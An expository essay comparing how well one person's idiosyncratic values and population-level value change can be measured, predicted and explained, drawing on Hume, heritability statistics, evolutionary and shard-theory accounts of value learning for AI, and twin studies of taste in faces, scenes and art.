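# Can one person's idiosyncratic values be specified as well as value change in a population?

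## What it means to specify a value, for one person and for a population

People differ in what they value, and a society's values change over time. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume distinguished personal differences from those of time and place. After critics have done all they can to settle their disputes about poems and plays, he wrote, two sources of variation remain: "the different humours [temperaments] of particular men" and "the particular manners and opinions of our age and country". Many people would guess that the manners of an age are much easier to specify than the humours of one person. Surveys can track a nation's opinion of divorce for decades, but it is hard to say why one listener loves a string quartet and her sister does not.

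Hume held that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, and he traced most disagreement to a fault in one of the parties, such as prejudice, lack of practice, or a perception too coarse to pick up what is in the work. On this view, anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is wrong. But two readers who are free of these faults can still disagree because they differ in temperament or live in different times and places. Hume called such differences "entirely blameless on both sides" and thought no standard could reconcile them. He excused differences in manners only when they were innocent. He thought a modern reader should put up with ancient princesses who carry water from the spring, but he considered it a real flaw when a poet describes vicious conduct without marking it as blameworthy.

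Scholars still dispute how much disagreement this leaves among good critics. Some stress the passages where even the best critics diverge, while Shelley and Costelloe take these critics to be ideal judges who never disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*.

One of Hume's own examples shows how easily humours and manners are confused. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty, and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Hume classes this as a difference of humours, but many twenty-year-olds share a liking that comes with being twenty. An idiosyncratic value, strictly speaking, sets one person apart and does not follow from membership of a species, a culture or a demographic group. In Hume's example, it is the part of a reader's love of Ovid that age, schooling and country don't explain.

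### Values, preferences and tastes

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, and it shows in their judgements, choices and reasons. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. Economists can often work with preferences alone, because they can model behaviour from observed choices without asking the reasons for them. Sotala (2016) argued in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that a ranking without reasons cannot explain how values change or how they extend to new cases.

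Two of Sotala's examples show why knowing people's preferences is not enough to specify their values. In one psychological test, children choose between a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and receive the treats on the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and get two. Read as preferences, their choices would mean that they want fewer treats. In the second example, American law once gave landowners unlimited ownership of the space above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Somebody who knew only that people ranked unlimited ownership above limited ownership could not have worked out what they would want after this invention. They would also need to know the reasons for that ranking to see that landowners lost little from the change and travellers gained a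 great deal. Sotala's own definition of values is more speculative. It treats them as concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake.

In *The heterogeneity of human value types*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the related complaint that standard utility theory does not fundamentally distinguish a liking for one flavour of jelly bean from a Muslim's taboo against pork. People will trade away the jelly bean but not the taboo.

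Taste is a person's pattern of liking and disliking things such as pictures, songs and faces. Philosophers often define it more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains that Kant required a judgement of taste to be both subjective and universal, meaning that the judge relies on her own feeling but holds that everyone should agree. Psychologists who collect ratings set that claim aside and measure only how far people agree. Their ratings are evidence about values, but sometimes weak evidence, since a person can rate a painting highly because it matters to her or because it would match her furniture.

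Specifying a value means stating it well enough to measure it, predict judgements in new cases, and explain where it came from. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A waiter can predict a regular customer's order every time without knowing why she never varies it. A biographer may convincingly explain why a composer loved folk song but still fail to guess which of two unfamiliar songs he would have preferred.

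The same tests apply to value change in a population, which is a change over time in how values are distributed in the group. One example is a shift in the average answer to a survey question. Measuring it means estimating that average with a known margin of error, predicting it means forecasting the next survey's results, and explaining it means finding what caused the answers to change.

### A rating, taken apart

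Suppose many people rate many pictures. Statisticians write each rating as a sum:

rating = general mean + object effect + person effect + person-by-object interaction + noise

The object effect is how far a picture's average rating across all raters is above or below the overall mean. The person effect is how far one person's ratings tend to be above or below other people's. After subtracting the overall mean and these two effects from a person's rating of a picture, the part of the remainder that repeats when the person rates the picture again is the interaction, and the rest is noise.

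Two hypothetical raters, Anna and Ben, score a harbour scene and a portrait from 1 to 7. Each gives a picture the same score every time, so the noise is zero.

| Rater and picture | General mean | Object | Person | Interaction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, harbour | 4 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 7 |
| Anna, portrait | 4 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Ben, harbour | 4 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Ben, portrait | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 4 |

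The harbour has an average rating of 5 and the portrait 3, but Ben prefers the portrait. His disagreement appears only in the interaction column, where the two entries for each picture add up to zero. They must cancel, because any surplus would be common to the raters and would count as part of the object effect. Averaging over people therefore removes private taste completely, however large it is, and leaves shared taste.

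Private taste lies mainly in the interaction, but the two are not identical. Anna's +0.5 could mean that she enjoys pictures more than Ben does, or only that she gives high marks more readily. The interaction can also include shared preferences. If older people generally prefer portraits, that pattern is part of the interaction unless the equation includes age. A researcher who collects each rating only once also cannot separate the interaction from noise, so Ben's apparent fondness for the portrait might be a whim of that afternoon.

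The split between shared and private taste also depends on what is measured and how. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, raters mostly agreed about how masculine a face looked but mostly differed about how trustworthy it looked. The shared part of the variance was larger when raters answered yes or no instead of using a graded scale, and when the faces were more varied. Any estimate of private taste, including those from twin studies, is therefore specific to the question, scale and set of objects used.

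### What averaging gains, and what it loses

Averaging many people's answers lets survey researchers detect small shifts in a population's values. Suppose answers to a question about the importance of leisure have a standard deviation of 1. Researchers survey 1,600 people, and ten years later they survey a new sample of 1,600. Each mean has a standard error of 1/√1600, or 0.025, and the difference between the two means has a standard error of √2 × 0.025, about 0.035. A shift of 0.1 in the population mean is almost three times that standard error, so the researchers would detect it about four times in five at the usual 5% significance level.

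The precision of one person's single answer depends on its reliability, which is how closely a person's answers agree when the same question is repeated. Researchers usually estimate reliability as the correlation, across many people, between answers on two occasions. The standard error of measurement is SD × √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, the error is about 0.63 SD, six times the shift found in the surveys, and the 95% interval extends about 1.24 SD either side of the answer. To detect a shift of 0.1 SD in this one person with the same confidence as in the population, a researcher would need 640 answers on each occasion, and the person would have to forget every earlier answer before giving the next.

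Real instruments have the same weakness. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, examined six tests that infer attitudes indirectly, in several cases from how fast people sort words and pictures. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, whose public website used to label a score of 0.35 on the race version a moderate bias. The 95% interval around that score ran from 0.02 to 0.68, or from almost no bias to a strong one. Psychologists had used such tests for 25 years, mostly to compare groups, and almost nobody had calculated how precise they were for an individual. Cummins and Hussey also point out that the formula above wrongly assumes everyone is equally consistent. They preferred to calculate a separate margin of error for each person by resampling that person's own responses.

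I would not read too much into the contrast between 0.035 and 0.63, though.

The comparison holds the individual to a stricter standard than most purposes require, because one person's position rarely needs to be known to within 0.1. On this scale the stable differences between people have a standard deviation of √0.6, about 0.77. Ten independent answers would cut the error for one person to 0.2, which is precise enough to tell whether someone is well above or well below the average. Averaging also cancels only errors that point in different directions, so if the wording of a question pushes everyone up by 0.2, a sample of 1,600 will not remove that error.

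Reliability also limits prediction. Even predictions based on each person's exact long-run answer would correlate at only about 0.77 with the answers people give on a single day, a limit researchers call the noise ceiling.

The surveys measure these aggregates well, but aggregates capture only limited information about a population. If everyone in one country answers 4 on a seven-point scale, while half of another country answers 1 and the other half 7, the means are identical even though the answers are very different. Reporting the spread would show that difference, but it would still miss individual changes that cancel out. If each person swapped opinions with someone who disagreed, everyone's opinion would change between surveys while the distribution stayed the same.

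Averages can even produce a pattern that fits nobody. Psychologists have commonly reported that liking follows an inverted U as pictures grow more complex, with medium complexity most popular. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) broke this curve down for abstract digital art and found two groups of people, one that liked complex patterns and one that liked simple ones. Averaging two such groups can produce an inverted U. If one group rates low, medium and high complexity 1, 4 and 5, and the other rates them 5, 4 and 1, the averages are 3, 4 and 3.

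### Heritability

Populations and persons get mixed up again when researchers ask where tastes come from. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a given population that goes with genetic differences between people. It equals the genetic variance divided by the total variance. A common way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half. Doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations gives a rough figure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, the correlation in height is 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, so the heritability is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.80.

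Heritability divides up the variance in a population, and a single person has no variance to divide. A heritability of 80% for height therefore doesn't mean that 80% of one person's height comes from genes. This is the most common misreading, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained of it in 1974. Genes have a great deal to do with why humans have two legs, yet the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, because most of the differences come from accidents and surgery. Heritability can also change without any change in people's genes. If genetic and environmental variance are equal, heritability is 0.5. Halving the environmental variance, for instance by giving every child similar schooling, raises it to 0.67.

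Lewontin's deeper objection was that dividing up variance does not separate genetic from environmental causes in a person's development. Dickens and Flynn used basketball as an example. Tall, athletic children get more coaching, so identical twins get similar coaching even when they grow up apart, and its effect is counted as genetic. The same problem would arise for musical taste if a child got piano lessons because of a slightly better ear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin, though Sesardic and a few others defend causal readings of heritability. Miller is therefore right to refer to differences between people within a culture when he writes that every value behaviour geneticists have studied so far shows some heritability. His claim could be true even if there were no gene for anyone's love of a particular painting, and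 it does not explain that love.

### The claim at its strongest

Hume also made an early version of the claim that persons are harder to account for than populations. In an essay from the collection *Political Essays* (1994), he proposed as a general rule that what depends on a few persons is largely a matter of chance, or of "secret and unknown causes", while what arises from a great number often has "determinate and known causes". One of his reasons was that a slight bias in a die may not appear in a few throws but will certainly prevail in many. A coin that lands heads 52% of the time looks fair over ten tosses, but over 10,000 it should produce about 200 more heads than expected from a fair coin, which is four times the standard deviation.

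This argument is hard to fault on measurement, but it is less useful for explanation. Ten thousand tosses show that the coin is biased, but not whether the cause is its weight, its edge or the way it is thrown.

The strongest version of the claim therefore has to go beyond the die and hold that one person's idiosyncratic value is harder to measure, predict and explain than a change of values in a population, and would remain so even with as many answers from the one person as from the many. On this view, the obstacle is how such values arise. A listener's taste might come from a teacher, a wet summer and a record left behind in a rented flat, and nobody else went through the same sequence to serve as a comparison. The listener may not know the cause either. In a population, the same influences, such as schooling or rising incomes, act on thousands of lives at once, and the accidents of individual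 lives largely cancel out.

Some evidence already counts against the part about measurement. *Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (2025) describes a method for building a picture of what one person considers, for example, a trustworthy face, and the results were reliable for single individuals. But a mental picture of trustworthiness is still some way from a value, and the method does not explain how the person acquired it.

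The part about explanation has a different weakness, which is that every respondent in a national survey lived through the same wars, booms and changes of law. Surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of how far opinion moved, but it doesn't provide a comparison country where those events did not happen.

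## A proposal to define human values by what evolution built in

Evolution is the obvious candidate to explain what people care about in nearly every country and century, such as the survival of their children. A nation's wars, booms and changes of law cannot explain that, though they may explain why its values moved in one decade and not another. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Roger Dearnaley, 2025) proposes to define human values by what evolution built in. The definition is meant for value learning, a plan in which an AI system studies what people value and then acts on it, because such a system has to be told what to look for. The best-known answer, which Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2004, is whatever humanity's wishes would converge on if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up together for longer. Dearnaley objects that nobody can say whether those wishes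 would converge at all, or on only one answer.

Dearnaley proposes instead to define human values as the evolutionary adaptations people have about outcomes. An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The examples range from flowers, seashores and temperatures of about 75°F to truth, honesty and freedom within limits. Some adaptations serve a person and her relatives, such as the wish for all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are compromises that allow people to live in groups, such as the sense that most of that money belongs to other people.

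The definition does not yet describe human values in detail. Dearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test, and that researchers would almost have to finish the field before they could give such a description. But the definition points to a kind of explanation that a survey cannot give. Dearnaley suggests, for instance, that people like flowers because flowers grew in good places to gather food. The definition also allows that evolved tastes can be mistaken. A love of sugar and fat suited hunter-gatherers but now gives people diabetes, which most of them don't want.

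### What a partial ordering leaves out

According to Dearnaley, the moral intuitions that people share through evolution give only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes. A partial ordering leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, whereas a complete ordering ranks one outcome in every pair as better or both as equally good. The rankings in a partial ordering must still be consistent, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

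Here are four possible futures for a town with one concert hall:

- A: everyone has enough to eat, and the hall plays Brahms.
- B: everyone has enough to eat, and the hall plays Debussy.
- C: there is a famine, and the hall plays Brahms.
- D: there is a famine, and the hall plays Debussy.

Almost anyone, from any culture, would rank A and B above C and D. That ranks four of the six pairs, but not A against B or C against D. Ignoring ties, there are 24 ways to order four outcomes from best to worst. Only four fit this partial ordering, with A and B first in either order, then C and D in either order.

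Economists represent a complete ordering with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Many utility functions are compatible with this partial ordering, which requires only that both well-fed towns score above both starving ones. The four towns could score 10, 9, 2 and 1, or 9, 10, 1 and 2. A machine that cared only about the number of paper clips, a stock example in AI safety, would score a starving town above a well-fed one if the famine freed up steel for more paper clips.

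Suppose Nora, who lives in the town, has loved Brahms since she was fifteen and finds Debussy insipid. She ranks the futures A, B, C, D, and her neighbour ranks them B, A, D, C. Both rankings fit the definition, so it doesn't distinguish Nora's values from her neighbour's. If the hall had twenty composers to choose from, there would be 20!, or about 2.4 quintillion, ways to rank them in the well-fed town, and the definition would allow all of them. It also doesn't specify how strongly Nora prefers A to B. She might pay a week's wages or only a bus fare to get A instead.

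A missing ranking is different from indifference. If Nora were indifferent between the two programmes, free coffee at the Debussy concerts would be enough to make her prefer them. A manager who mistook the species' missing ranking for indifference would see no harm in dropping Brahms altogether.

In the comments under the essay, Dearnaley accepted this limit. The definition covers only what the great majority agree on because they share the same genetic adaptations. Dearnaley raised the case of a minority of 2–4% whose gene variants gave them different values, but did not say what should happen to them. One commenter thought the disagreement was far larger, arguing that shared genetics still produces several blood types, so it might produce several ethical types too, and that politics looks closer to an even split on matters people cannot settle individually.

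The same commenter doubted that a liking for flowers mattered to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because people can satisfy most aesthetic preferences without any public policy. Dearnaley replied that an AI planning a city has to know and respect that people like flowers, and that their liking flowers is reason enough to plant some. The commenter answered that a system can understand a taste without sharing it, and that sharing it might even be a nuisance if AI systems began demanding pot plants for their data centres.

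The two are closer than they sound, since Dearnaley asked for knowledge and respect, and a planner can have both without enjoying flowers. But Nora's taste is much harder to understand than one nearly everyone has, because understanding it requires facts about Nora, and the definition supplies none. Her taste is also not always a private matter, because a town with one hall and 52 Fridays a year has to decide how often to schedule Brahms.

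Dearnaley allowed the definition to cover more values by including conditional rules. Suppose that people who grew up when their society seemed to be in danger consistently gave more weight to social cohesion and less to individual freedom. If that tendency were an adaptation, the definition would include it as a conditional rule. Dearnaley offered this as a hypothetical, without evidence that people work this way. Such a rule would be the same for everyone but would still give people different values. It would be easier to apply to populations than to individuals, because a war puts a whole generation through the same dangerous childhood. To cover Nora's love of Brahms, the definition would need a rule that produces it from something like having an aunt who played the Clarinet Quintet whenever she babysat.

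### Why genes may be unable to refer to Brahms

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a reason to think that genes could not produce that love more directly. Turner starts with a programmer who wants an AI to value trees for their own sake. Training will probably give the system a concept of a tree, but nobody knows beforehand which of its connections will encode that concept, so nobody can write the code that finds it and attaches a reward.

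Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle. A person's concepts probably sit in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, whose fine wiring probably starts out random. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. So no gene could specify a circuit that fires only when someone is thinking about death and makes her afraid. Turner thinks the same is true of circuits that detect whether she is thinking about her family or whether the person in front of her has higher status. Genes can specify circuits attached to the senses, because the nerve cells leading out of the eye are in predictable places, so they could specify an inborn detector for cute faces.

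Perhaps concepts end up in the same relative positions in most brains, so a circuit could find them there. Turner answers that people born blind develop a very different layout. In their brains, a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet they care about other people.

A more promising suggestion is that genes could specify a concept by examples. One critic imagined a genome that stored, in effect, a few crude pictures of trees and attached a reward to whichever brain cells later responded to them most. Death might be recognisable in the same way, as what follows grave illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Another critic pointed to the old parts of the brain that regulate the body. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so the thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon becomes connected to the old fear circuits without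 a gene having to specify that thought. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

After one discussion, Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 8%, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022, partly because of a 1950s argument about newly hatched chicks. Their pecking looks inborn, but it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Both percentages are one researcher's judgement, unsupported by experiment. The dispute also matters less for Nora than for the fear of death, because evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to store something about death or trees, but not about Brahms, who was born in 1833.

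We can't work out which values people learn just by comparing the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain, though people sometimes use this comparison to argue that the brain must learn most of what it knows. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. Genes certainly can't list the connections one by one, but a short program can produce a very intricate pattern.

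### How a liking could grow out of simple rewards

If genes supply little more than simple rewards, most of a person's values must come from experience. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises such an account by Turner and Quintin Pope. They call values "shards", influences on a person's decisions that become active in particular situations. In one example, a friend smiles at somebody's joke, and the smile triggers an inborn reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell the joke. Over time these thoughts become a lasting pull towards friends.

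*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* retells another of their examples, about a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to keep track of where it might be. Eventually the child makes plans about juice, though no gene contained the idea of a pouch.

Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain Pope and Turner drew on, applied the idea to more personal likings. Somebody might like a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, her neighbour and five thousand other things, but she doesn't have a gene for each. Genes probably influence her sense of taste and her sense of beauty. If she had her first kiss by the river, she would probably like the river a bit more.

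Nora's love of Brahms could have the same kind of history. The aunt's attention and the late bedtime were rewarding, and the quintet was playing at the time. This is at least the right sort of explanation for an idiosyncratic value, because it combines a learning process everyone shares with evenings only Nora had.

But it would have been nearly useless as a prediction. The same evenings could have left Nora with a love of clarinets, or of her aunt, or of staying up late. To predict which, a researcher would need a record of what rewarded her, how strongly, and what she was thinking just before, and nobody has such a record of anyone's childhood. Byrnes also complained that Pope and Turner use "values" for what he would call desires. The theory explains more about a pull towards juice than about the reasons people give for what they care about.

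### Miller's objection

In October 2022, Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory gives genes too small a role. He called it a relatively "blank slate" theory, in which people inherit a few crude rewards and get everything else from experience. He cited decades of research on twins and families as evidence against it. He noted that political values are about 40% heritable, and that religious values, moral attitudes, food preferences and even consumer choices are heritable to some degree. A 2015 analysis that pooled studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%, and found that growing up in the same family typically made very little difference.

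Miller also thought the theory predicted the wrong effect of age. If genes set up the reward system before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall as people grow up, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He also thought the argument about inaccessible concepts would rule out things genes are known to do. Genes build a spine without access to a finished one, so he saw no reason they would need to locate the concept of death to build a fear of it.

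Pope and Turner accepted most of the figures, and Pope had guessed that genetic differences explain about half the variation in any trait, including values. But they disputed how genes influence values. Reward systems can differ genetically between people, and they keep working for life. Pope argued that breeders could not have produced tame foxes unless foxes' reward systems already differed genetically.

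Byrnes explained the effect of age with a hypothetical girl, Alice, whose inborn rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas. She never hears any as a child, but as an adult she meets more people, reads more, and comes across arguments for them that appeal to her. In a population of people like Alice, heritability would rise with age even though no gene refers to authoritarianism. Turner made a similar point about mathematics. Mathematical skill appears to be heritable, but our ancestors were under no pressure to be good at mathematics, so genes probably affect this skill through something more general, such as how certain brain regions learn.

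As for the spine, Turner agreed that evolution can favour people who avoid death. But it is unclear what the genes build to get that result, and a circuit that recognises the idea of death is only one possibility. This seems a fair answer, and it makes heritability weak evidence for either side. Political values could be 40% heritable because genes somehow encode opinions, or because genes make some people more easily frightened and frightened people tend to vote alike.

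Another commenter questioned what Miller had inferred from the small effect of families. Researchers nearly always carry out heritability studies within one culture. A cultural influence on everyone changes the average but not the differences between people, which are what heritability describes. These studies could therefore completely miss a large change in a population's values. For example, approval of divorce could double in a country within thirty years while the heritability of attitudes to divorce stayed at 40%.

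### How culture changes heritability

Culture can change how much difference people's genes make, as well as how alike their surroundings are. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability*, illustrate this with skin cancer. Genes for pale skin increase the risk of cancer in strong sunlight. If everybody starts to wear sunscreen, these genes make less difference and the heritability of skin cancer should fall, which they call masking. Tanning salons would have the opposite effect, because they raise the risk more for some skin types than for others.

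Suppose again, using invented numbers, that genetic and environmental variance start out equal, so heritability is 0.5. If sunscreen halves the effect of every relevant gene and changes nothing else, genetic variance falls to a quarter of its original value, because variance scales with the square of the effect. Heritability then drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

Uchiyama and colleagues knew of no study that had tested their predictions about skin cancer, but the logic is sound, and it applies to changes in taste as well as technology. Before the 1920s, Europeans associated a tan with work in the fields. Then Coco Chanel got sunburnt on the French Riviera and, so the story goes, her fans copied her tan. When sunbathing is fashionable, genetic differences in skin have more chance to affect who gets skin cancer.

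It is harder to guess whether the heritability of musical taste would rise or fall. In a village with one choir and no radio, inherited differences in how people respond to loud or dissonant sound would have little effect on which music they preferred. Cheap recordings would let people choose music that suited them, which might raise heritability. It might then fall again if some people grew up with recordings and others did not. Uchiyama and colleagues say skin cancer has no single heritability, and the same must be true of musical taste.

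A further complication is that parents pass on habits as well as genes. Estimates of the heritability of IQ usually lie between 0.5 and 0.8, but *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024) reports that they fall to between 0.29 and 0.42 in models that account for cultural transmission from parents. Growing up with parents who play Brahms at home could inflate an estimate for musical taste in the same way. Miller is still right that genetic differences matter, but his percentages describe particular societies at particular times, most of them rich and Western, and could change as those societies do.

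### Weather and climate

In an earlier essay, Dearnaley had discussed how far culture can change what people value, out of concern that AI systems might alter the values they were supposed to learn. Dearnaley thought that culture has a strong influence, as the difference between French and American attitudes to food shows, but that it works within limits. Many religions have tried to restrain the sex drive, for example, and a few that succeeded almost died out as a result.

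Within those limits, Dearnaley expects the path of a society's values to be chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until they dominate the result. The Lyapunov time of a chaotic system is roughly the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. If forecasters know the present state to one part in a thousand, their error will be as large as the thing they are forecasting after about seven Lyapunov times, since *e*⁷ is about 1,100. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely would gain them only another seven. This is why nobody can forecast rain for a particular afternoon three months away. People can still predict that January in London will be colder than July, because climate is the range within which the weather varies. Dearnaley thinks the range of a society's values may likewise be predictable even when their path is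 not.

So far this is only an analogy. Meteorologists have measured how fast their forecast errors grow, but Dearnaley offers no such figure for cultures. A thirty-year forecast of a culture's values would be hopeless if its Lyapunov time were two years, but might be fairly easy if it were two centuries. Dearnaley also assumes that the genes behind human values have changed little in 300,000 years, but expects genetic engineering to greatly widen the range of possible human values.

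The argument also weakens the idea that the accidents of individual lives cancel out in a large group. Accidents cancel out only if they are independent, and in a chaotic system a small one can spread until it affects everyone. Dearnaley notes that the peculiarities of different cultures largely average out across the world at present, but that cultures are growing more alike, which would leave fewer differences to average out.

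Populations would then be predictable in much the way that a person is. Someone who has known Nora for years could safely predict that she will still like warm, densely written music at sixty, but not which composer she will like most.

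## Twins who rated the same pictures

Nobody can rerun Nora's childhood to see whether she would come to love Brahms again. The nearest substitute is an identical twin, who would share her genes and probably the babysitting aunt, but might still prefer Debussy. Psychologists have compared the tastes of hundreds of twin pairs, mostly in faces and pictures.

### How the twin design works

The design needs a trait on which each person gets one score, such as the average rating she gives to abstract pictures. Doubling the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations, as in the example of height, gives only the heritability. The full design divides the variance in the scores into three parts:

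- A, the genetic part, which is the heritability
- C, for common environment: everything besides genes that makes twins raised together alike
- E, for unique environment: everything that makes them different

Identical twins have all of A and C in common. Fraternal twins have all of C in common but only half of A. So

identical-twin correlation = A + C

fraternal-twin correlation = ½A + C

and the three parts add up to 1. Take invented correlations of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ½A = 0.15, so A is 0.30. That leaves 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for C, and 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for E.

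The answer can be wrong if any of four assumptions fails. The first is that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If relatives give identical twins the same records because they look the same, researchers count the resulting similarity as genetic. The second is that parents do not choose each other for the trait. When art lovers marry each other, their fraternal twins are genetically more alike for this trait than researchers assume, so A comes out too low and C too high. The third is that genetic effects add up. If some gene variants matter only in combination, A comes out too high. The fourth is that genes and surroundings act independently, which they don't if the more musical child gets the piano lessons.

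Doubling a difference also doubles its sampling error. With 550 identical and 215 fraternal pairs, about the size of the main study below, the 95% interval for A in this example runs from about 0.03 to 0.57. Researchers therefore also fit simpler models, one without C and one without A, and keep one if it fits about as well. This makes the interval much narrower, but it assumes that the part they dropped is zero.

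### Separating private from shared taste

A single score can't describe a person's taste in pictures, and psychologists had trouble measuring even how far people's tastes agree. Many wrote that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, but Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once More* that they had misread Cronbach's alpha, the statistic most studies reported. Alpha estimates how closely the average ratings from one group of judges would match those from another group of the same size. It rises with the number of judges, so eighty judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 still produce an alpha of 0.90.

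The correlation between two judges' ratings, typically between 0.3 and 0.5 for faces, also doesn't show how much of their taste is shared unless we know how consistent each judge is. If each judge's own ratings correlated at only 0.4 from one week to the next, even a correlation of 0.4 between judges would mean that all stable taste was shared.

To separate the person-by-object interaction from noise, Hönekopp had people rate every face from 1 to 7 and then rate them all again a week later. Hönekopp's beholder index is the private part of stable taste:

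beholder index = interaction variance / (interaction variance + variance between faces)

In the first experiment, 31 judges rated 77 faces. Differences between the faces accounted for 34.0% of the variance in ratings and the interaction between judge and face for 32.7%, so the index was 0.49. It was 0.56 in a second experiment with Asian, Black and white judges and faces, and 0.44 in a third with 100 students. Private and shared taste were therefore about equally strong.

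These figures leave out how generously each judge rated faces in general. Counting that as private taste raises the index to between 0.57 and 0.65. Hönekopp had some evidence that it should count at least partly. Judges who gave higher ratings tended to look at the faces for longer, which suggests that they liked the faces more and were not just using higher numbers.

The index depends heavily on which faces people see. It averaged 0.84 when Hönekopp reanalysed only the moderately attractive faces, and fell to 0.35 with only the most and least attractive ones. The variance from private taste hardly changed, at 0.64 in one set and 0.68 in the other, but the variance from shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26.

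Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to art in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. Ninety-five women in Vienna, most of them psychology students, rated 100 little-known abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, again twice. Among the half who followed their own taste, the index was 0.74 for paintings and 0.36 for faces. These women disagreed more about the paintings, since the private variance was about twice as large for paintings as for faces (1.34 against 0.68). If the paintings had only been more equal in appeal, like Hönekopp's middling faces, the shared variance would have been lower but the private variance would not have been higher.

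The women also rated consistently. A woman's ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.71, on average, with her own a week later, but at only about 0.20 with another woman's. Two sessions were enough to pick up a pattern of taste that was largely her own.

The other half of the women had to guess what people in general would like. Their average ratings correlated with those of the women who followed their own taste at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. People apparently know quite well which faces others find attractive, but have a much vaguer idea of which abstract paintings others like. Leder and colleagues had no accepted way to test whether differences between the indices were statistically significant, though the gap between art and faces is large.

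It also fits results for other things. Starr (2023), in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, reports an earlier study in which shared taste made up 66% of the stable variance for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 11% to 12% for buildings and 8% for artworks. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* applied Hönekopp's index to voices and found that taste in them was mostly private too.

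### Twins and faces

In 2015 Laura Germine of Massachusetts General Hospital and Jeremy Wilmer of Wellesley College combined the two methods. They first tested the face preferences of more than 35,000 volunteers through a website, then had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of fraternal twins rate 200 faces, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). Medical News Today reported that two people picked at random agreed 48% and disagreed 52%, after an adjustment for people's inconsistency with themselves. This is close to Hönekopp's even split.

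The New Statesman (2015) reported that unique environment accounted for 78% of the differences between people and genetic differences for the other 22%. Growing up in the same home accounted for none. Germine and colleagues contrasted this with the ability to recognise faces, where most of the differences between people are associated with genes.

Sutherland, Burton and colleagues (2020) studied first impressions of character in *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Once bitten, twice shy......twins study sheds light on trust*, 1,264 twins rated faces for trustworthiness, attractiveness and dominance. Here too, unique environment accounted for more of the differences in trust than genes or a shared home.

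### Three kinds of picture

Both teams had also collected ratings of other pictures. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* to test whether the results for faces held more widely.

Their main sample was Germine's 1,115 identical and 432 fraternal twins from the Australian Twin Registry, aged 45 on average. The twins had rated 50 abstract images, 50 scenes and 200 faces from 1 to 7. The abstract images included kaleidoscopic patterns, fractals, satellite photographs and coloured electron microscope pictures, and the scenes included classrooms and construction sites. To measure consistency, Germine's team had shown 15 of the abstract images, 15 of the scenes and 60 of the faces twice.

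Bignardi and colleagues checked their results on Sutherland's sample of 815 identical and 416 fraternal twins. These twins had rated 50 scenes and 100 faces from 1 to 9, but had not rated abstract images. They rated 24 of the scenes and 50 of the faces again.

The researchers excluded anyone who gave the same rating to every picture of one kind, and anyone whose two ratings of the repeated pictures correlated below 0.5. They also dropped a few extreme scores. In the main sample, 752 of 773 complete pairs remained for scenes, but only 649 for abstract images. The results for abstract images therefore describe people with fairly consistent taste in them, and would probably be noisier in the general public.

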